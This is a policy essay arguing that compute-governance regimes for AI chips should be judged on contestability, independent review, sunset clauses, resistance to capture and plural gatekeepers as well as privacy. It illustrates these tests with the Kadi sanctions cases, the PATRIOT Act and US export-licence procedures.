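# Judging compute governance by more than privacy: contestability, review, several gatekeepers, expiry and resistance to capture

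## Why privacy became the test for compute controls

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Engineers count it in chips or in the arithmetic operations that chips perform (FLOP). Compute governance means using control over AI chips, data centres or cloud access to influence who builds or runs powerful AI, and how. For example, the United States already limits exports of advanced chips to China, and several governments pay for computing time for academic researchers.

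Supporters often present compute governance as a middle path between leaving AI development alone and watching everybody who owns a computer. They say a state can restrict or monitor the very largest computing facilities while leaving ordinary people's computing unwatched. People therefore tend to ask first whether a compute control works without surveillance of individuals.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

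AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first built to draw images on screens. Between about 2010 and 2012, researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs, which let the networks grow much larger. In the policy literature, "AI chip" usually means the high-end version used in data centres. Developers link thousands of these chips to train a model but need far fewer to run a single copy of it. Performance has tended to improve predictably with more compute, so developers have kept buying more chips. According to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

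*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of why governments can control compute. In it, nineteen researchers from universities, non-profit groups and OpenAI compare compute with the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, and find four properties that set compute apart.

Large-scale compute is detectable because the facilities that house it can cost billions of dollars and need building permits and an industrial-scale power supply. One cluster that Amazon announced held 20,000 chips and drew more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is also excludable, because users must either possess the chips or rent them from someone who does, and the owner can always disconnect the machine. Access to data and algorithms can't be controlled this way once they have been published. In the 1970s the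 US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each one performs. Very few firms supply it. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs at the time of the report. A rule that binds a handful of companies can therefore reach almost every large buyer.

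Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this account. Finding a data centre on a satellite image does not reveal what runs inside it. To learn that, a government needs the owner to monitor customers and report on them, which raises privacy concerns.

### No control and total surveillance

The option of no control has serious defenders, though few of them want no rules at all. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues for "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to research and develop new algorithms without first asking a regulator. He accepts precaution for some uses, such as automated policing with facial recognition, but rejects control over development itself.

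The usual reference for the opposite pole is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Deterrence would fail there because a few people would use the bomb whatever the penalty, and a few would be enough to devastate civilisation. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless preventive policing and global governance become far stronger. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true.

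Bostrom then sketches one form the policing might take, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a neck-worn device with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the feed in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that covering the entire world population would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output in total.

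Compute controls belong to a more modest part of the same paper. Bostrom lists restricting access to materials, instruments and infrastructure as one countermeasure. He calls it a great way to mitigate some threats but useless against those whose ingredients are already everywhere, like glass and batteries. For biological risk, he suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody else needs to own the machine. The argument for compute governance is that frontier AI resembles this case, because compute is scarce, expensive and already for rent from a few large providers.

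A rule about data centres looks mild next to a freedom tag, and the most visible difference between them is surveillance, which probably explains much of why privacy became the dividing line. But privacy is an odd test even for Bostrom's own example, because the Panopticon includes privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts, and the system can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Most readers will still object to it because of what the officers can do to people. Bostrom himself worries that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a special interest might capture a world government and keep control permanently.

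### The case for the middle path, as it stood in 2024

Sastry and colleagues support the claim with two figures, the first being the share of chips a control would affect. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. (Their percentage for the second share, 0.00026%, is closer to 1 in 385,000.) A rule confined to those chips would not cover phones, laptops, cars or games consoles.

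In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, directed the Commerce Department to write know-your-customer rules for foreigners who rent enough compute to train a model with 10^26 operations. No developer had completed a training run of that size at the time. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting the compute for one would cost at least $100 million, more than any individual could afford and, in their view, more than any university lab or start-up could.

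The $100 million estimate was, if anything, low. It is based on Nvidia's H100 chip running at 30% of a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, at about $5.60 per chip-hour. At that speed and price, 10^26 operations would take about 94 million chip-hours and cost more than $500 million. $100 million would cover about 2 × 10^25 operations, the estimated size of the training run that produced OpenAI's GPT-4.

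The privacy conclusion follows fairly directly from these numbers. A cloud company would have to identify only customers who spend about this much, and it could spot them without reading anyone's files, using records it mostly keeps already, such as chip-hours, chip types and how the chips are networked. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues conclude in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that identity checks on direct purchasers of very large amounts of compute would place almost no privacy burden on consumers. That seems right for 2024.

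### Whether the hardware still separates in 2026

All of this depends on AI hardware staying distinct from consumer hardware. The sharpest challenge came early, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, pointed out that GPUs for training models are the same kind of hardware as GPUs for games, and held that the world had more computing capacity in games than in AI. Volunteers could pool their machines over the internet, as they had done for the protein-research project Folding@home. If that works, people can get around a limit on data centres, and a government can stop them only by policing home computers. Howard quotes Yonadav Shavit, a researcher who studies ways to monitor training through the chips themselves and who called surveillance of personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".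 On Howard's reading, the middle path either doesn't work or requires surveillance too intrusive to count as a middle path.

The disagreement is about whether scattered, slower machines can do the work of one tightly connected cluster. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues judged massively decentralised training technically infeasible. They added that nothing fundamental rules out linking many gaming GPUs, and that the loss of performance might not deter a determined actor.

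The separation appears to hold for frontier training in 2026, though the evidence is thin. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog essay from July, observes that AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, unlike the computers of the 1970s, which shrank and spread. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, writes that frontier developers train on specialised clusters that only a handful of firms and states can use. Both are passing remarks in works on other subjects, and neither author measures what a network of gaming cards can now do. Still, developers would hardly pay for ever larger data centres if scattered consumer hardware did the job nearly as well.

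The line is weaker below the frontier. Running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Altering one can take less, as when researchers in 2023 removed the safety training from Meta's openly available Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given level of ability each year. If a regulator keeps the threshold fixed, abilities that once required frontier-scale compute will fall below it, while ordinary firms will cross it as their use of compute rises. If the regulator lowers the threshold to keep covering those abilities, it will reach smaller and smaller users, which brings back the privacy problem.

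Sastry and colleagues would leave small machines ungoverned. They argue that society should use the time it has, and the compute it can still govern, to build defences against whatever people do with those machines. Leaving small machines out protects privacy, but anyone who thinks the worst dangers will come from small models has reason to find this approach inadequate.

### What the same authors asked for beyond privacy

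Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for compute governance, and only two deal directly with privacy. One is that governments should exclude small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from the regime. The other is that when a control involves sensitive information, governments should use methods that reveal as little as possible, ideally hardware that reports only a single bit, compliant or not.

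The remaining guardrails would make sense even if no personal data were involved. Controls that act in advance should apply only to harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. Regulators should review their thresholds, lists of controlled items and methods at least once a year, and check whether the controls achieve their purpose. The model is the US programme for dangerous pathogens, whose list the responsible agency must by law review every two years. Lastly, every control should carry substantive and procedural safeguards, in statute where possible. Substantive safeguards limit which controls a regulator may impose, what information it may demand and from whom. The proposed procedural safeguards include public comment on draft rules, protection for whistleblowers, inspectors general and consumer advocates inside the regulator,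 judicial review, advisory boards and public reports.

The list is sensible but brief. It leaves open who may go to court and what a refused applicant is entitled to know. A yearly review is also weaker than an expiry date, because a power can remain in force after a bad review.

These safeguards respond to a worry about power, for which Sastry and colleagues cite Thierer and Howard, two critics of the whole approach. Thierer argues that regulatory remedies for AI could create dangers worse than the ones they address, including limits on liberty and hostility between nations. In a 2023 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he goes further and calls authoritarian government control over computation a very real existential risk, which policymakers may be accepting to avoid a hypothetical one. Howard criticises licences for developing frontier models. Under licensing, he argues, newcomers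 would need permission to compete with established firms, and an undemocratic board would have the final say over who may build the technology. He expects people who want power to seek seats on such boards, and he sees licensing as a strong path to regulatory capture, in which a regime is steered towards the interests of those it is meant to restrain.

Both men were writing about proposals in 2023, and their claims are predictions. But Sastry and colleagues largely accept the concern. They warn that remote off-switches create security holes, that central records of who owns what attract thieves, and that companies may try to use the state's new authority for their own ends. Heim and colleagues add that officials could have more opportunities for corrupt or power-seeking behaviour. Several people who wrote the 2024 report worked at OpenAI, one of the companies such rules would govern, and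 its summary describes suspicion of bias towards developers as healthy.

### A refusal that passes the privacy test

In a hypothetical case, an agency must approve every order of more than 500 data-centre AI chips. A university orders 800 for a research cluster that its medical and physics departments will share. The form gives the university's name, the number and type of chips, and the building's address. The agency keeps no files on students or researchers and cannot see what the cluster would run. Six weeks later, it refuses the order in a one-line letter that gives no reason, and it hears no appeals.

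This regime passes the privacy test because it monitors no individual and leaves every laptop on the campus alone. But the university cannot find out why the agency refused its order, so it cannot correct a mistake or offer to change its plans. No court or outside official can review the file and reverse the decision. No other body can approve the chips, and the agency did not need another body's agreement to refuse them. The agency's authority has no end date, so the legislature never has to vote on it again. And no one has to show that the refusal served public safety rather than, for example, a rival laboratory with a connection at the agency.

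## Five further tests and how to score them

Philosophers, lawyers and economists have argued for decades over the same complaints that the university makes about the agency, in connection with terrorist sanctions, wiretaps and the weight of trucks. Their work suggests five tests to use alongside privacy: contestability, reviewability, sunset, resistance to capture, and pluralism of gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is any body whose decision determines whether someone gets or keeps compute. It can be an agency, a cloud provider, a chipmaker or the holder of a cryptographic key. A denial is any decision that withholds, withdraws or disables access to compute, including a decision to add a name to a list that has this effect.

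### Contestability

A regime is contestable if the affected party can learn of a denial and its grounds, and can answer the body that makes it.

The philosophical case for this comes from republicanism, a tradition that defines freedom as independence from another's arbitrary will. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, starts from Isaiah Berlin's picture of a free choice as a set of open doors. For Berlin, a choice is free if nobody has shut any of the doors, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut a door whenever he likes but hasn't. People still walk through as they please, but only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this domination, and he thinks it makes people unfree even if the doorkeeper is kind and never shuts a door.

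Suppose the agency had approved the university's 800 chips. Nobody would have interfered with the university, so Berlin would have had no complaint. On Pettit's account, the agency would have had as much power over the university as if it had refused. A physicist who expects to order again next year has a reason not to criticise the agency in public. So a low refusal rate is weak evidence that a regime is harmless.

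Every law disappoints somebody, so Pettit does not conclude that states should give up such powers. He proposes a "tough-luck test", under which the losing side should have reason to see a decision as bad luck rather than the work of a will hostile or indifferent to them. For that, people need several kinds of control over government, including the ability to find out what officials have done and challenge it.

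An earlier paper, Pettit's *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), gives a more practical argument. Elections are fairly good at finding policies that the public would support, but worse at screening out policies that serve only a majority faction or a few well-connected insiders, which Pettit calls false positives. Individual challenges catch some of these. Pettit compares the people who bring them to newspaper editors, who sometimes rewrite an article but more often influence it because writers anticipate their objections.

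How well a compute regime does on this test depends on whether the gatekeeper must tell the applicant about the refusal, whether the reasons are specific enough for the applicant to rebut, and whether the gatekeeper must consider the reply.

There is serious doubt about whether Pettit's domination argument applies here. He writes about citizens and their basic liberties, such as speech and association. Bulk access to data-centre chips is not obviously a basic liberty, and many of the parties that chip controls exclude are foreign companies, which have no claim to an equal share in controlling the state that refuses them. The argument is therefore weaker for a foreign chip buyer than for a domestic university. The argument from error applies to any applicant, because a gatekeeper that never hears a reply is slow to discover its mistakes.

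### Reviewability

A regime is reviewable if someone independent of the gatekeeper can examine a denial and overturn it. Pettit argues that the courts, tribunals and ombudsmen who hear challenges must be distinct from the people who made the decision, because otherwise they won't test it properly and the challengers won't trust them.

The standard account of what such a reviewer does comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone doesn't meet this definition, because publishing information doesn't oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. Consultation before a decision doesn't meet it either, because the actor hasn't yet done anything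 to answer for. An agency that posts yearly totals of refused chip orders is transparent, but on this definition it is not accountable to anyone for refusing the university.

Bovens deliberately writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions", because ombudsmen in many countries can't punish officials yet often obtain redress. The reviewability test is stricter than his standard, since an unsuccessful applicant needs the decision reversed, but his point justifies partial credit for a reviewer who can only make recommendations. The scorer checks whether the reviewer is independent of the gatekeeper, whether it can see the evidence behind the refusal, and whether its ruling binds the gatekeeper soon enough to matter.

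Governments usually answer that the evidence is secret. A refusal to sell chips may rest on an intercepted message or an informant inside a smuggling ring. If the applicant sees the file, the source is lost, and even a short summary may reveal which front company the investigators have found.

The United Nations and the European Union had this argument over Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a Security Council committee put Kadi on its list of people linked to al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets. He sued in the EU's courts. The EU authorities had given him neither the evidence nor the reasons for his listing, according to a press release on the law firm Carter-Ruck's website (2013). The Court of Justice annulled the EU measure in 2008. The European Commission then sent him the UN committee's summary of reasons, considered his comments,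 and kept him on the list.

Kadi sued again, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice explained how judges should deal with secret evidence (the judgment is on BAILII). The authority must disclose at least a summary of its reasons. If the listed person disputes them, the authority must show that they are well founded, and he does not have to disprove them. The authority may ask to keep evidence from him for security reasons, but it cannot use secrecy as grounds for withholding evidence from the court, which decides whether the security reasons are valid. If they are, the court can let him have a summary, and it must consider how far his inability to answer the evidence reduces its value. If the authority will not show the evidence to the court, the court decides without it. One well-supported reason is enough to keep someone on the list.

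The UN committee had given five reasons for listing Kadi. The court thought four of them were specific enough for him to answer, but that none was sufficient to keep him listed. The Commission had only ever had a summary of the reasons. One reason concerned an appointment Kadi made in 1992. The court accepted that this might have justified listing him in 2002, but said that without further support it could not justify keeping him on the list after 2008.

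In 2009, between Kadi's victories, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson for the al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, interviews the petitioner and reports to the committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council. The UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) lists 102 cases completed by September 2024. Petitioners won 71 and lost 31. By then the office had also made 22 standing arrangements for access to classified information.

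A success rate of 70% shows that an outsider can reverse security decisions in large numbers while some of the evidence stays secret. It doesn't mean that 70% of the list was wrong, because people with good cases are more likely to apply. But the office depends on governments to cooperate, and in the two cases it completed during the six months before the report, seven states did not respond. The Ombudsperson also thinks that many listed people don't know the procedure exists.

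European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that the Court of Justice found the UN's Ombudsperson procedure still fell short of effective judicial protection. The court concluded that its own review was therefore all the more necessary. Its legal adviser, the Advocate General, had argued instead that the Ombudsperson's existence allowed for lighter court review.

The case is a better response to the secrecy objection than to complaints about delay. The UN committee removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him, and a laboratory that waited that long for chips would receive obsolete hardware.

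### Sunset

A sunset is a date on which a power ends unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of the power must then find a majority to keep it, whereas without a sunset its critics would need a majority to repeal it. Jacob Gersen, a law professor, writes in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that legislators know more at renewal than they did at the start. He argues that this makes temporary laws attractive for newly recognised risks, and AI fits that description rather well.

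Only an end date on a power counts for the expiry test. If officials do not renew the power, it lapses and the user is free of the control. An end date on a permission has nearly the opposite effect, because the user loses access if officials do nothing. For example, an export licence may run out after a few years, and chip firmware could stop working unless a regulator approves it again.

The best-known American example is the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The remaining two covered court orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and Congress renewed them several times over the next five years.

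During those years the National Security Agency was using the business-records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. The public learned about this in June 2013 from documents that the contractor Edward Snowden leaked. At the next deadline, in June 2015, Congress let the provisions lapse briefly and then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. The provisions expired again in March 2020, and Congress did not revive them.

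So the sunset did little for over a decade. It then mattered a great deal because by 2015 the public and legislators knew how the government was using the power. A deadline forces a vote but doesn't supply the facts, so a regime that keeps its denials secret will benefit less from a sunset than one that publishes them.

Evidence from the American states is also mixed. From 1976, most of them passed laws that closed agencies automatically unless the legislature renewed them. Richard Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) found that about a third of those states had repealed or suspended the laws. Reviewing the agencies took a lot of staff time.

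Supporters of a control can also object that the danger won't end when the power expires. A divided legislature might let a useful power lapse by accident. The executive may also find another way to continue the control, as US presidents did when they used emergency powers to keep export controls in force after the statute had lapsed. Scoring therefore depends on whether the law sets an end date for the power, whether renewal requires a vote informed by a public record of how officials have used it, and whether the executive can continue the control without that vote.

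It also matters what the expiry date applies to. The UN's power to keep people on the al-Qaida list has no end date, but the mandate of the Ombudsperson who reviews those listings ends in June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. If the Council failed to agree on a renewal, the sanctions would continue without the Ombudsperson.

### Resistance to capture

Regulated firms can capture a regime, but an official or a ruling party can also steer it away from its stated purpose. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture by industry, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. Firms want things from the state that they can't easily get in a market, above all barriers against new competitors. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for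 trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks and where road haulage threatened railways less.

Part of the explanation is that when a measure helps many people a little and hurts a few people a lot, the few have more reason to lobby and find it easier to organise. Pettit notes this in explaining why he would move some decisions away from elected politicians. Chip controls look vulnerable to this imbalance because the largest AI developers are few and rich, while many of the firms that a strict licence would keep out don't exist yet and so can't lobby.

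But capture is easier to allege than to prove. A safety rule may benefit both the public and the incumbents who can afford to comply. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), complain that scholars often infer capture merely because an industry benefited. Under the standard in their book, an accuser must first say what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could contradict. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

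The rival laboratory's connection at the agency would not meet this standard. The case would come close if the agency had approved similar orders from the rival's partners, its own technical staff had recommended approving the university's order, and the rival had asked a senior official to block it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which leaves regulation useful but less useful than it should be. Weak capture is a reason to repair a regime, while strong capture is a reason to abolish it. Critics of AI licensing often cite evidence of weak capture and then recommend abolition.

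To score a regime's resistance to capture, one can ask whether the law limits the grounds on which a gatekeeper may refuse or grant an exception, and whether the gatekeeper must disclose its contacts with interested firms. In practice, the test is whether anyone has produced evidence of capture that would satisfy Carpenter and Moss, but a lack of such evidence means little if outsiders cannot examine the gatekeeper's work.

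A regime that does well on review and expiry may become easier to capture, because these safeguards give lobbyists openings. Appeals favour applicants with good lawyers. Each renewal date brings interested firms back to the legislature and gives politicians a chance to ask them for support, as Rebecca Kysar argued about expiring tax breaks in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006).

### Pluralism of gatekeepers

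A regime is pluralist if no body can decide alone. Pettit points out that republican writers since Polybius have distrusted rule by one person or one corporate body, though they never agreed on how to divide power. For compute, how power is divided matters as much as the number of gatekeepers. A regime in which any one of three gatekeepers may grant access is very different from one in which all three must agree.

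Suppose each of three gatekeepers wrongly refuses a safe applicant 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can grant access, the applicant is refused only when all three err, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three must agree, the applicant is refused when at least one errs, with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 27.1%. If two of the three must agree, the applicant is refused when at least two err. Exactly two err with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%, and all three err with probability 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%.

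This is a case of k-of-n approval, where a decision takes effect once k of n named parties have signed it. A safe applicant is denied approval when at least n − k + 1 gatekeepers refuse.

Wrongful approvals, by contrast, become rarer as more gatekeepers must agree. If each of three gatekeepers mistakenly approves a dangerous applicant 10% of the time, the applicant gets through in 27.1% of cases when any one can grant approval, and in 0.1% when all three must agree. Requiring two of the three to agree again gives 2.8%.

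These figures hold only if the gatekeepers judge independently, which is often unrealistic. Three agencies may consult the same blacklist or rely on the same intelligence report. In a simple model, the gatekeepers share one source in half of all cases and all give the same answer, which is wrong 10% of the time. In the other half, they judge independently. The correlation between any two gatekeepers' errors is then 0.5.

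| Who must approve | Safe applicant refused, independent errors | Dangerous applicant approved, independent errors | Safe applicant refused, correlation 0.5 | Dangerous applicant approved, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single gatekeeper | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.1% | 18.6% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 18.6% | 5.1% |

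When gatekeepers' errors are correlated, the error rate under every rule moves back towards the single gatekeeper's 10%. Three agencies that read the same file are therefore close to being one agency. A correlation of just 0.1 raises wrongful denial under the any-one rule to about 1.1%, eleven times the rate for independent gatekeepers.

The best rule also depends on how bad a dangerous approval is compared with a wrongful refusal. If ten of 1,000 applications are dangerous and gatekeepers err independently, a two-of-three rule refuses about 28 safe applicants and approves 0.28 dangerous ones on average, compared with 99 and 1 for a single gatekeeper. Requiring unanimity would prevent another 0.27 dangerous approvals but add about 240 wrongful refusals, so it is better only if a dangerous approval is more than about 890 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Letting any one gatekeeper approve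 is better than two-of-three only if that ratio is below about 11.

Another weakness of the any-one rule is that dangerous applicants will look for the most careless gatekeeper, so their chance of success depends on that gatekeeper's error rate, not the average. Unanimity has the opposite defect because it gives every gatekeeper a veto, including one that an applicant's rival has captured.

Scoring a regime requires knowing how many bodies must approve, whether any one of them can refuse alone, and whether they have separate sources of information and answer to different authorities. A regime in which a single body decides scores zero. One with several gatekeepers gets only partial credit if any of them holds a veto or if they all rely on the same source of information.

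### The scoring scale

Each test has three possible marks: absent, partial and strong. The partial mark is needed because domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and someone may be dominated even if nobody has total power over them.

Every regime gets one mark for its text and another for its practice. Text is strong if binding rules satisfy all of a test's questions, and partial if they satisfy only some or leave the matter to the gatekeeper's discretion. Practice is strong if the safeguard has changed outcomes in more than an isolated case or has visibly restrained the gatekeeper. It is partial if the safeguard works rarely or too late, and absent if the safeguard has done nothing when it was needed. A bill that has not become law has no practice to score. Privacy is scored on the same scale, and a regime is strong on privacy if it collects nothing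 about individuals beyond the identity of direct buyers of large amounts of compute.

The mark for text can be higher or lower than the mark for practice. On reviewability, the UN arrangement scores partial for its text, because the committee or the Council can reject a recommendation to remove a name, but strong for its practice, because 71 petitions have succeeded. On sunset, its text scores absent.

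Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a generous appeals procedure does not make up for a captured agency and may even have contributed to its capture.

### The case for keeping privacy as the only test

The privacy test has the advantage of simplicity. A legislator can read a bill and see fairly quickly whether it requires anyone to monitor individuals. Scoring six tests with two marks each takes more judgement, and an opponent of any control will always find a test that it fails. The tests are therefore better used to describe a regime than as conditions for passing a bill. They are still worth using, because the agency that refused the university would get full marks if privacy were the only test.

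The argument for acting quickly is stronger when a gatekeeper wants to cut off a running system than when it refuses an application for chips. A refused applicant has no chips while an appeal is pending, so a slow appeal costs money and delays research but doesn't make anyone less safe. In Kadi's case, the Court of Justice ruled that authorities did not have to warn a person before first freezing their assets, since a warning would let the person move the money. They did have to give reasons and hear a reply before deciding to keep the freeze in place. A compute regulator could likewise disconnect a cluster first and justify the decision within days.

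The hardest argument to answer against appeals is that they produce more wrongful approvals, which could be catastrophic. The advance controls that Sastry and colleagues would allow are for irreparable harms, where a wrongful approval matters most. Suppose a gatekeeper errs 10% of the time in each direction, and everyone it refuses appeals to a reviewer who also errs 10% of the time. Wrongful refusals fall from 10% to 1%, but dangerous applicants also get a second chance, and their success rate rises from 10% to 19%. If ten in 1,000 applications are dangerous, the appeal is worth having only if a dangerous approval is less than 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Anyone who expects a single bad approval to kill large numbers of people will put the ratio far higher.

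But reviewers can be more careful than this, because they see fewer cases and, under the approach in Kadi's case, can read the secret file. If a reviewer still corrects nine wrongful refusals in ten but mistakenly lets through only one dangerous applicant in a hundred, the share of dangerous applicants who are approved rises from 10% to 10.9%, and the break-even ratio goes from 99 to 990. That is a considerable improvement, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks no number of wrongly refused universities could outweigh one catastrophe.

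## US export licences: denial, appeal and the courts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, already decides, order by order, which foreign buyers may have advanced American AI chips. Unlike the hypothetical agency that refused a university its 800 chips, BIS must notify applicants, give some reasons and allow them to reply. It also hears appeals, but it decides them itself, and Congress has removed most of the courts' usual power to review its decisions.

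### From application to denial

Suppose the university is in Malaysia and has ordered its 800 chips from a server maker in California. Exporters already needed a licence to send such chips to China and some other countries. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS extended the requirement in November 2026 to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher than normal risk that buyers would pass the chips on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sales to buyers in those five countries are exempt if the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. So the server maker needs a licence to supply the university, but perhaps not to supply an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia.

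If the server maker is unsure whether the controls cover its chips, it can ask BIS to classify them, and BIS must answer within 14 days. BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the export regulations on applications, sets the timetable for the licence itself. That timetable starts when BIS registers the application in its electronic system.

During the first nine days, BIS checks the paperwork. It can then approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If a department misses the deadline, BIS may proceed as though that department had no objection.

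When the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair usually decides the case after reading the recommendations and hearing anything the applicant wants to present in person. The U.S. Code allows the committee to settle disputes by majority vote only for jet engine technology, commercial communications satellites, and "emerging or foundational technology". A department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to two higher committees and finally to the President.

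| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Day reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Referral | Each department recommends | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| Request to escalate | A dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Request to escalate | The head of a dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
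| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | The head of a dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to exactly 90 days, which is the limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. In practice it can take much longer, because the count leaves out the time the applicant spends answering questions, the time officials spend checking the buyer abroad, and any talks with foreign governments. An application doesn't succeed by default if BIS runs late. BIS's web page *Operating Committee (OC)* gives the 14 days for the committee's chair as an average rather than a limit. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS processed applications more slowly on average over those eighteen months, amid high staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

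Only departments can use these stages of escalation. The server maker gets one appearance, before the Operating Committee, and the university gets none.

Suppose Defense recommends denial, the chair agrees, and no department escalates. By about day 63, BIS must send the server maker a written notice that it intends to deny the licence. The notice must state the legal basis, any changes that would make BIS reconsider, the name of an official who can discuss the case, and how to appeal. BIS must also set out the specific considerations behind its decision, but only as far as national security and foreign policy permit. That exception could remove the details an applicant most needs, since "risk of diversion" is hard to rebut without knowing which front company BIS is worried about.

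The server maker has 20 days to respond. If it hears nothing from BIS by the 45th day after the date of the notice, the denial becomes final, so officials can reject even a long and careful reply without answering it.

The company then has another 45 days to appeal under BIS's *Part 756*. The appeal goes to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS and may hand the case to a deputy or another BIS official. The Under Secretary can refuse a hearing, but must decide "within a reasonable time" and give written reasons. That decision is final. Anyone the denial directly harms may appeal, so the university could perhaps appeal in its own name. But BIS sends the notice only to the applicant, and the 45 days run from the date on the notice.

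A company that holds a licence has less protection than an applicant, because BIS may revoke a licence, in whole or in part, without notice.

### The Entity List

BIS can also act against a buyer before anyone applies for a licence, by adding the buyer to its Entity List. Exporters then need a licence to send that buyer any item the regulations cover, and BIS normally presumes it should refuse. The list dates from 1997 and first dealt with the spread of weapons of mass destruction. BIS (2008) later widened the grounds for listing and stated explicitly, for the first time, that a listed party may ask to be removed. A listing now requires reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that a firm's activities are, or might become, contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests.

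The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Commerce chairs it, State, Defense and Energy have seats, and Treasury joins where appropriate. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add a firm and a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. The committee also decides who counts as a "validated end-user", a trusted foreign buyer that can receive certain items without individual licences. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant that status but only a majority to take it away, so both sets of voting rules favour restriction.

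The effect is large. If each of five members errs independently 10% of the time, as the section on pluralism assumed for simplicity, a majority will wrongly list a harmless firm in about 0.9% of cases, but a harmless firm already on the list will fail to win a unanimous vote for removal 41% of the time. Making removal harder than listing is defensible if delisting a real smuggler would do far more damage than keeping a harmless firm on the list, but it also means that mistaken listings tend to last.

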